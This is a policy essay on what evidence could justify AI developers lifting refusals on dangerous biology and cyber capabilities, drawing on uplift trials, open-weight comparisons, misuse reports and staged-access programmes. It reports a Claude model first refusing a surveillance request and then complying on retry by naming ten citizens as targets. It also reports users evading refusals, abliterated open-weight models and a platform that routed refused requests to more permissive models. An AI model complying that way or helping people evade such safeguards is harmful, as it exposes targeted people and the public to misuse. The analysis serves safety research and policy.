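In an Anthropic trial on reconstructing a virus, which Vaccaro and colleagues include in their review, the uplift ratio was 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A developer that had lifted a refusal because 1.32 seemed acceptable would have needed to reconsider with the next model.

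A safety result can still apply to a newer model if that model is no better at the relevant tasks and people are no better at using it. Hong and colleagues expected both the models and people's use of them to improve. They pointed to newer models built for biology that made fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the main weaknesses in their trial. They also warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

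Vaccaro and colleagues propose saving time by predicting uplift from test scores. Researchers would use past trials to work out how scores on standard tests relate to uplift, then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores alone. They would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the estimate crossed a set threshold.

This could help a developer decide which models to test. It is a weaker basis for lifting a refusal, because a new frontier model often scores higher than every model in the past trials, and the estimate is then an extrapolation. Test scores may also predict practical success poorly. The models in the laboratory trial did well on biology tests, but almost nobody who used them finished the core tasks.

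A developer could instead run the trial on its most capable unreleased model, with refusals off. If that model gave novices acceptably little help, the same would probably be true of the developer's weaker, already released models, which could support lifting their refusals. If the model helped novices substantially, the weaker models might or might not do the same, so the developer would have to test them separately.

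## Evidence from models and users that the refusal does not reach

Uplift trials use volunteers in place of attackers, but outside the laboratory some real users already get answers that a cautious developer withholds. This raises a serious objection to the argument so far, because the harm from those answers is at least partly observable. The developer could watch what happens and use it as evidence about its own refusal, much as courts learn from what defendants do after a lenient judge releases them.

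### Where people already get answers

AI developers differ in what their models refuse. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models in the test. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved writing software exploits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. CAISI's biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the higher rate does not establish that GLM-5.2 is more useful to an attacker.

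GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model. Z.ai publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it and remove its refusals. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove refusals from the open-weight models it tested. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models with their refusals removed.

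Users also get past the refusals on closed models, as GAO's investigators did. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, describes hundreds of users who asked chatbots about things like making pathogens airborne. In several cases the chatbots gave detailed instructions. One user reportedly got a guide to making the poison ricin and then said they wanted to kill their parents. Companies routinely ban such users, but no American law directly requires them to tell the authorities. A ban is sensible, but the developer can then no longer observe the user and may never learn what they did with the answer.

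None of this evidence comes from a randomised experiment. People who want a blocked answer have a reason to choose a model that gives it, so a permissive model may attract an unusually large share of attackers. Any harm they did would overstate the harm a stricter developer would add by lifting its refusal, since those attackers already have their answers.

### What open-weight models can show

If people have freely used a capability for a year and nobody has seen any harm from it, that is some evidence that another developer could safely lift its refusal on the same capability. The inference holds only if there is an open-weight model that really has the capability, and open models trail closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through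 most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months.

The true lag may be longer. In its May estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. This is the same weak standard as "no significant difference" in an uplift trial. Requiring the open model to score higher lengthens the average lag to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI notes a bias in the other direction, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. For a developer that wants to lift a refusal, overrating open models is the more dangerous error,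 because the developer would treat a record that shows no harm as evidence about a capability that nobody had been using.

Claude Opus 4 is an example of how the inference might work. It scores 143 on Epoch's general capability index. Nine weeks after its release, the Chinese company Alibaba published an open-weight version of its Qwen3 model that scores 146. By the time Anthropic retired Opus 4 in June 2026, anyone had been able to download a model of roughly similar general ability for almost eleven months. If no harm came of it, Anthropic had some free, outside evidence for lifting the biology refusal on Opus 4. But the margins of error on the two scores overlap widely, and a general index is a poor measure of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

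No amount of harmless use of an open model can show a developer what people would do with capabilities that only frontier models have. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, an open model released two months later, at best matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps, and warned against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. Evidence is most needed for refusals in the newest models, which have abilities that GLM-5.2 lacks.

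Outside researchers don't need permission to turn off an open-weight model's refusals and test it, but such tests can reveal danger sooner than they can establish safety. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. That is good evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show how many criminals will do the same.

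### How much harm anyone would notice

Even where an open model has the capability, someone has to notice the harm and connect it to a model. Over any period, the expected number is

$$\text{observed incidents} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{chance of detection and attribution}$$

If a year passes with no observed incident, the rule of three implies that the expected number of observed incidents was probably below 3. If investigators would detect every successful attack and trace it to a model, the expected number of successful attacks was probably below 3 too. If they would detect and trace only one attack in ten, the limit rises to 30.

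The invented developer, which needs to cut its odds from 1:4 to 1:100, can calculate how much such a year would lower them. It could assume that an equally capable open model would lead to one successful attack a year on average if lifting the refusal is harmful, and to none if lifting it is safe. With perfect detection, a year with no detected attacks lowers the odds to about 1:11, and reaching 1:100 takes a little over three such years. If each attack has a 10 percent chance of being detected, one such year lowers the odds only to 1:4.4, and reaching 1:100 takes 32 years.

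A 10 percent chance of linking an attack to a model is plausible. It would result if investigators recognised half of all attacks as deliberate and linked a fifth of those to a model. Some releases of a pathogen could pass for natural outbreaks. Even when an attack is obvious, finding the culprit is hard. According to a summary from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the United States is "still not fully ready to determine responsibility" for the next one. Investigators would then have to find out which model the culprit had used. The developer of a closed model can search its records, but a model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no records with any company.

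The developer of a closed model sees what its users ask but withholds the answers, while people who use an open model with the refusal removed get answers to questions that nobody else sees.

Attribution hardly matters for the worst harms. If no engineered epidemic has occurred, then none has occurred with a model's help, and nobody needs to trace anything. This makes a clean record more informative about conspicuous catastrophes than about fraud or hacking, which happen all the time without AI. For a very large catastrophe, the chance of detection may be close to 1. But if the fear is of one such event in 100 years, a clean year is still almost no evidence against it.

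Lifting a refusal may also change the number of attempts. Few people try to commit biological attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise. Setting up an altered open model takes some skill and initiative, while anybody can open a popular chatbot. If lifting a refusal on the chatbot brought ten times as many attempts with the same success rate, the developer would have to multiply the limit from the open model's record by ten.

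### The delay between access and harm

A record without harm is also weaker evidence than its length suggests, because an attack takes time to prepare. In the RAND interview, Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path. The attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

The comparable open model had been available for almost eleven months when Anthropic retired Opus 4. If a project takes six months, only people who started within the first five could have finished by then, so less than half of the record is informative. If a project takes a year, nobody could have finished, so none of the record is informative.

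The time attackers need to prepare adds to the lag between closed and open models. Suppose a capability reaches open models four to seven months after it first appears in a closed one, and a serious project then takes a year. The first attacks with the open model would come 16 to 19 months after the closed model's release, and the absence of attacks before then would not be evidence either way. Opus 4 did not stay in service that long. For a capability that attackers can use within hours, such as finding a flaw in a website, the preparation time is negligible, so the absence of attacks becomes evidence almost as soon as open models have the capability.

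### What developers' misuse reports contain

Developers do see some misuse of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of accounts whose work could support developing biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private company.

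Of the cases in the report, one from May 2026 comes closest to showing what happens after a refusal. A classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed work, at a military research institute, aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

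Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The company then saw code that tested whether sensitive questions were reaching the more permissive models, and signs that the chikungunya research was continuing. It learned this only because the operator came back to Claude. The refusal evidently did not stop the project, but nobody outside it knows how useful the competitor's answers were, or whether Claude's help would have sped up the research.

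In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning to adapt highly pathogenic bird flu to mammals. All of this work took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked it. Anthropic judged that the two models had given "primarily clerical" help and that a more capable model would have given substantially more. This may well be true, but it is an estimate based on reading the conversations, and nobody observed the same researcher working without a model or with a better one.

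In the other three cases, the classifiers blocked little or nothing. Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and one told it to keep the identity of some of the toxins vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, so they let most of this work through. These users got real answers, but the outcomes are still unknown because Anthropic saw only documents and computer designs, not what anyone later made in a laboratory.

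The cases show that people with access to laboratories want help with dangerous biology and will go to some trouble to get around a company's controls, but not that anyone attempted an attack. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm, nor does it regard the cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

A developer also cannot calculate a rate of misuse from these cases, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and could choose only from the misuse it had detected. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are also weak evidence about novices, since a virologist with a state laboratory needs different help from a beginner.

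Cyber misuse leaves much clearer traces. The same report describes criminals who used Claude to break into companies and, in one case, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In another report, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. There are many victims, the damage appears within hours or days, and the developer often has a record of the commands. For this kind of harm the objection is largely right, because evidence does accumulate. But most of it is evidence of danger, since a report of misuse is a reason to strengthen a refusal, while the absence of a report may mean only that the developer missed something.

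Even when a developer sees a refusal fail, it may not see the consequences. In one surveillance case, Claude first refused to produce a report for Chinese security work, then complied when the user tried again, naming ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic could read the list but did not report what happened to the people on it. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the system ran on local models and Anthropic had no access to it.

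Outsiders sometimes supply the missing evidence. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research from the University of Cambridge on the militant group Boko Haram, whose members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. This is evidence of use by people who plainly intend violence, but the group made bombs long before it had chatbots, so researchers cannot tell from its attacks alone how many the models made possible.

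### If the answer is available elsewhere

The missing comparison is central to the marginal-risk argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the risk of an open-weight model is what it adds to the risk from existing technology, such as search engines, given the defences already in place. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found that the research of the time was not good enough to determine this added risk.

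To apply the argument to a refusal, someone only has to show that attackers can get the information anyway, not that it is harmless. Suppose 90 percent of the people a refusal would stop can get equally good help from an open model. Lifting the refusal then does only a tenth of the harm it would otherwise do, which lowers the invented developer's loss ratio from 100 to 10 and the factor it needs from 25 to 2.5.

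That calculation leaves out legitimate users, who can switch models too. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, refusals from advanced closed models blocked part of the company's own investigation, so it used open-weight models instead. If 90 percent of legitimate users can switch easily, the loss from keeping the refusal also falls by 90 percent and the loss ratio returns to 100. The argument supports lifting the refusal only if attackers switch more readily than legitimate users. They may, since a determined attacker has more reason to set up an altered model than a student with one question, but nobody has measured the difference.

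Cost is unlikely to stop either group. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the help may not be equally good. As long as open models trail by several months, a refusal on a frontier model withholds help that people cannot get elsewhere, and AISI values that delay because it gives defenders time to prepare. A refusal can therefore be worth keeping for half a year even if an open model will eventually make it pointless.

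Critics also doubt that online information is as accessible as the argument assumes. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio told Transformer that typing a question and getting a full synthesis is starkly different from "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces. The uplift trials support him only in part, since models helped novices far more at a computer than in the laboratory.

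The baseline for comparison also rises as models improve. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percent over the last one, an increase every developer considers acceptable. After ten models, the chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start. A developer can avoid this by measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet before any model answered. But it would then be measuring the total risk from AI, most of which its own refusal may be unable to prevent.

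## Staged access as a way to produce evidence

A developer that cannot learn enough from other companies' models can lift its refusal for some of its own users and watch what they do. Under staged access, it opens a capability to a small group first and to larger groups later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as a chance to monitor malicious activity and study potential harms, and notes that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. During a stage, the developer can in principle observe what happens after the model answers a request, which it cannot do while the model refuses.

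### A rollout as an experiment

To learn much from a stage, the developer has to set its rules in advance. Suppose a developer blocks questions about analysing malicious software. It could first lift the refusal for 500 security staff at 20 companies for three months. It would keep every request, the sender's name and the answer for a year. An incident would be any use of an answer against a system the user had no permission to test, or any theft of a user's login. One confirmed attack would end the stage and restore the refusal. Three months without one would open access to 5,000 people, provided the developer's monitors had also caught the misuse attempts it had planted to test them.

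A developer that defines an incident only after reading the logs can explain away almost anything in them. If it never specifies what result would open the next stage, the refusal stays in place even after a stage without incidents. Without a stopping rule, customers who have come to depend on the model may persuade the developer to continue after a warning sign.

A stage also has to stay closed to people who haven't been given access. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the model's parameters. Someone leaked the parameters 12 days after the service was first offered, which left little time to learn from the first stage.

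Developers usually pick the first users themselves. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board do it instead, partly to cover a wider range of uses. Outside auditors who get early access from the developer may also worry about losing it if they share unflattering results.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, and withheld the full version over concerns about uses such as fake news. Withholding a model is different from making it refuse, but OpenAI still had to decide when it knew enough to release the full version. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. According to Synced (2019), it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

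Between stages, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that the company found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and acknowledges that states and similar actors are harder to monitor. Four research organisations also studied the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. Cornell University tested whether people believed the text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the model's output.

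In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. This was a kind of stopping rule, although OpenAI did not say how serious the finding or misuse would have to be.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of all threats.

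The nine quiet months were weak evidence of safety. People could download each version and run it on their own computers, so OpenAI had no record of what they asked or what they did with the answers. It could see misuse only if someone discussed it in public or if the text could be traced back to the model. A careful propagandist would have avoided both, so a quiet nine months was about as likely if the model was dangerous as if it was safe, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1. OpenAI also couldn't withdraw a version once people had downloaded it, so a bad result could only have stopped the next release.

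The partners' studies produced better evidence, some of it unfavourable. People rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI said the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But the Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, although the company had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate.

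OpenAI went ahead partly because withholding the model prevented less than it had in February. It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI also wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The decision was easier to defend than it would be for weapons information, because spam and propaganda do limited damage per answer, which made the loss ratio lower.

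### The programmes of 2026

Today's trusted access programmes run on the developer's own service, so the developer can keep records and withdraw access. Leading developers were converging on selective access for their most capable cyber models by June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI already had a trusted access programme for cybersecurity, and Anthropic was preparing to expand its own.

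OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and intended work. Those it accepts get more detailed answers on subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses, but the models still block help with weapons.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of a related route for vetted organisations. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, describe research that fits their institution's mission, and confirm that they have controls against misuse by their own staff. They must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. The 24-hour rule would produce useful evidence if customers followed it, but a laboratory that expects to lose its access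 by reporting a doubtful case has a reason not to report it.

Anthropic began its cyber rollout in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It later added about 150 more (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers got similar models (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Anthropic then put Mythos 5 into security products whose users receive a finished result, such as a suggested patch, and cannot give the model instructions. This is a sensible way to spread the benefit at lower risk, but it produces little evidence about what people would do with direct access.

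In October 2026 Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives these terms as of December:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
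| Red Team Access | Organisations | Attacking systems with permission, developing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must prove its experience, for example with a testing accreditation, and confirm that it runs background checks and uses company-controlled devices. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. At every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

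The Life Sciences Verification Program is newer. Anthropic narrowed the biology refusals on Claude Fable 5 but still sent professional research questions to a weaker model, and it offered this programme to the scientists affected. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, and says the company had enrolled its first life science participants in partnership with the US government. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* was inviting life scientists to apply for access to the latest version.

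By early December 2026, none of these programmes was known to have published an incident count or specified a result that would open access to a wider group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* comes closest to stating a condition. It says the company would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Those safeguards would keep dangerous requests blocked while more people use the model. Building them would not show that Anthropic could safely answer those requests.

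Access has also changed for reasons unrelated to users' conduct. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, after a period of unavailability, once the US government had approved this and lifted export controls. Between October and December, Anthropic started accepting applications from companies that want to build defensive products on the programme's models. It did not link this change to a published result from earlier users. These programmes have stages, but the companies running them have not described them as tests of whether a refusal is necessary.

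### Five thousand users and no incident

Glasswing's existing members are moving to the Specialized tier, which has a limit of 25 users. If each of about 200 organisations filled its places, 5,000 people would have access. Suppose they used the model for a year and none of them did any harm with it. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the share of such users who would do harm in a year is

$$\frac{3}{5{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}700}$$

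If the developer then lifted the refusal for 100 million people and they behaved like the first group, the same limit would allow

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{3}{5{,}000} = 60{,}000$$

harmful users. There are probably far fewer, but a clean year with 5,000 people cannot establish that. Suppose lifting the refusal is harmful if one user in a million would carry out an attack, which is 100 people in 100 million. A group of 5,000 would then have a clean year 99.5 percent of the time. The invented developer's odds would move from 1:4 to 1:4.02, and cutting them by a factor of 25 would take about 3.2 million users.

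Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the vetted users as a random sample of everyone. The developer chose them because they are unlike the people the refusal is meant to stop. OpenAI wants its biology checks to separate credible researchers from people without a legitimate scientific need. The grounds for denying access in the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* include a main business outside defence, an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm, and a risk that someone could divert the capability or force the organisation to hand it over.

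The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the share of all applicants who would do harm, *a* the share of harmful applicants who pass the checks, and *b* the share of harmless applicants who pass. When *h* is small, the harmful share among the people admitted is roughly

$$h \times \frac{a}{b}$$

Better vetting makes a stage safer, but it also makes a clean record less informative about people who weren't admitted. Suppose the checks admit half of the harmless applicants and 1 in 100 of the harmful ones. The harmful share among those admitted is then a fiftieth of the share among all applicants. The developer therefore learns only as much about applicants in general from 5,000 vetted users as from 100 unvetted ones. The upper limit on the harmful share of applicants rises from 1 in 1,700 to about 3 percent, or 3 million people out of 100 million. If the checks were perfect,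 no harmful person would get in and the record would be clean whether or not lifting the refusal was safe, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

Applicants are a selected group too. An attacker may never apply if applying requires a passport and a selfie. People who do get in know that the developer has their name and can read their requests, so they may be more careful than they would be with an anonymous account. A stage with no detected misuse is therefore evidence that the developer can safely answer vetted people under supervision. That may justify admitting more people on the same terms, but it is very weak evidence that answering unvetted people would be safe.

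A developer could try to get around this by comparing groups that passed different checks, as researchers compare defendants released by lenient and strict judges. If lighter checks did not lead to more incidents, the developer would have some reason to relax them further. Anthropic's tiers don't allow a clean comparison, because the tier with the lightest checks also permits only the least dangerous work. Fewer incidents in that tier could be due to either the users or the restrictions on their work.

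Records may not last long enough to reveal slow harms. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos models by default, and exempts some customers. If an attack takes a year to prepare, the attacker's first requests may be deleted before investigators have a reason to look for them, unless monitors flagged them at the time. Under a system Anthropic is introducing, large customers will keep the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. This protects their privacy but makes the evidence depend more on their willingness to report their own staff.

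### What stages measure well

Measuring common events takes far fewer users. A model might accidentally damage a system by deleting files or running a security test that spreads to the wrong server. If this happens to 1 user in 100, a stage with 5,000 users should produce about 50 such accidents, enough to estimate the rate at between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. Vetted users are also more representative when measuring accidents, because well-meaning people still make mistakes, although experts may make fewer than beginners.

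False alarms are even easier to count. When a developer has already checked a user's identity and purpose, and a classifier still blocks that user's approved work, the block is almost certainly a mistake. Anthropic warns members of its cyber programme that they may still face such blocks, and their complaints can help Anthropic narrow the refusal for everyone.

Staged access can also reveal benefits that would go unseen under a refusal. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by the time Anthropic expanded the project. That count overstates the gain from access if older tools would have found many of the same flaws. A better estimate would compare the flaws found in similar software with and without the model, and count how many the owners fixed.

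A developer can test its monitoring during a stage by planting misuse. Staff or contractors make rule-breaking requests from ordinary accounts, and the developer checks whether the monitors detect them, just as red-teamers check their methods against a positive control. If the monitors catch all of 60 independent attempts, they probably miss fewer than 5 percent of attempts of that kind. Real attackers may behave differently, but the developer can run the test without waiting for one. The test also makes a clean record more informative, because the developer has some idea of how much misuse the monitors would have missed.

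The loss ratio, *L*, falls when evidence shows that the refusal harms legitimate users more than the developer thought, but the trusted-access programme raises it. Suppose professionals who now have trusted access bore 80 percent of the loss from the refusal. Keeping the refusal for everyone else causes only a fifth of the original loss, while lifting it would be just as dangerous as before. *L* therefore rises from 100 to 500, and the factor the developer needs rises from 25 to 125. Trusted access may be the best policy available and still make the general refusal last longer, because the people with the strongest reasons to complain no longer need it lifted.

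### How fast to widen access

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) presents an economic model of a similar decision, in which a society chooses how quickly to adopt a technology before it knows how much harm the technology will do. In the model, many sectors of the economy can switch to a more productive but possibly dangerous technology, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time. It is usually best to adopt slowly at first, then faster as disaster comes to seem less likely. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because it makes a mistake more harmful.

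Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, also from 2024, by changing the assumption about how society learns. If harms come to light only through real use, society learns nothing about them by waiting. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner and lets regulators respond sooner. The argument is stronger when society can reverse the adoption.

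An interim refusal has features of both models. Delay can be worthwhile if open-weight models provide evidence in the meantime. If only the newest model has the ability, the situation is closer to Gans's case. But his argument for speed depends on the harm appearing soon enough and clearly enough for someone to act on it.

Another invented example shows how slowly a small stage can produce evidence. Suppose full access would lead to an average of four attacks a year if lifting the refusal is harmful, and to none if it is safe. Suppose also that users in the small stage are typical of all users and that the developer eventually traces every attack. To cut its odds that lifting the refusal is harmful by a factor of 25, the developer must see no attacks over a period in which harmful access would have caused 3.2 on average. That takes about ten months with full access and 80 years with access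 for 1 percent of users.

A small stage limits the damage done between the first sign of trouble and the developer's response. If the developer needs three months to trace an attack and restore the refusal, full access leads to one further attack on average in that time, and 1 percent access leads to 0.01. This limit is valuable if the first attack is a break-in at one company, but nearly worthless if it is an epidemic. The developer must still observe the same amount of use before it can clear the model.

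In their 2023 working paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles consider algorithms whose effects on other people are very uncertain. They found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing before general release was enough to produce the best outcome for society. When tests are cheap, however, compulsory testing comes close if developers are also liable for the harm their algorithms do, even if that liability is capped.

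The three models treat speed differently because information comes from time in one, use in another and a test in the third. Irreversible harm strengthens Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting, since information that arrives after a sector is locked in comes too late to protect it. It weakens Gans's case for speed, because use may reveal the danger only by causing permanent damage. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model, it makes a test before release more valuable, if the test can detect the harm without causing it. A developer can safely test whether a medical chatbot gives wrong doses, but has to rely on stand-in tasks to test whether a model would help someone with a pathogen. Liability adds little when the damage would be many times what the company is worth.

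## What the evidence was when AI restrictions were loosened

Developers and governments do loosen AI restrictions, usually with some evidence. In five cases between 2022 and 2026, the evidence mostly concerned how well a filter sorted requests or resisted attack, and nearly all of it came from the company whose product was restricted.

### Claude Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries to the model and sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. With Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, the company had mainly worried about novices. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reported that Anthropic was now concerned about "well-resourced malicious actors" looking for help with highly risky research, and no longer considered its existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model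 with fewer safeguards, concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

The block covered far more than the requests Anthropic was worried about, and the company said so at the time. Its launch announcement described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal". Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that it was being "deliberately more conservative", so some legitimate scientific work would go to the weaker model. Anthropic later explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. People asking about their blood tests lost Fable 5's answers because the classifier was imprecise, even though no one thought those answers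 were dangerous.

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the refusal. It had rewritten the rules defining what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It had then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules and checked that it still "generally" reacted to harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends). In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now help more people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology, and give clinicians more support. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked and went to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still could not use Fable 5 for their research.

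Suppose the old classifier caught 1,000 requests and the new one catches 150 of them. If the new one still catches everything Anthropic considers harmful or dual-use, the other 850 were harmless by the company's own rules, and at least 85 percent of the original fallbacks were false alarms. If the new classifier misses some dual-use requests, a few of the 850 were not harmless, but the headline figure would be the same. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how many dual-use requests the new classifier misses, and Anthropic's announcement gives no number, only the word "generally".

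Even if testing found that the classifier missed no requests, that would show only that it sorts requests well, not what would happen if Fable 5 answered virology questions. The hypothetical developer's odds that its refusal is necessary would stay at 1 to 4.

Like trusted access, narrowing can make the rest of a refusal harder to lift, because it spares legitimate users without making the answers still refused any safer. If those users' losses are proportional to the number of fallbacks, an 85 percent cut in fallbacks raises the invented developer's loss ratio from 100 to about 667 and the factor it needs from 25 to 167. The real increase is probably smaller, because a virologist who can't use the model loses more than a student with a homework question.

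### A refusal with evidence behind it

Anthropic keeps the rest of the biology block partly because it has evidence that the model could enable harm. In the August announcement, it wrote that its capability assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that person could not find anywhere else. This is a much stronger claim than it made about Opus 4, when it could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

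Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, describes evidence of this kind in more detail. Anthropic did most of the human testing on an early version of the model without its safeguards. Experts in biology, chemistry and biological defence worked with it on scenarios for catastrophic attacks and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, rated the new model the same or lower, which suggests that Mythos 5 was at least as helpful.

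The model also passed Anthropic's threshold for notable ability (0.80) on two long virology tasks, scoring 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. In a separate exercise, PhD biologists paired with specialists in using language models had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but the card mentions no comparison group working without it.

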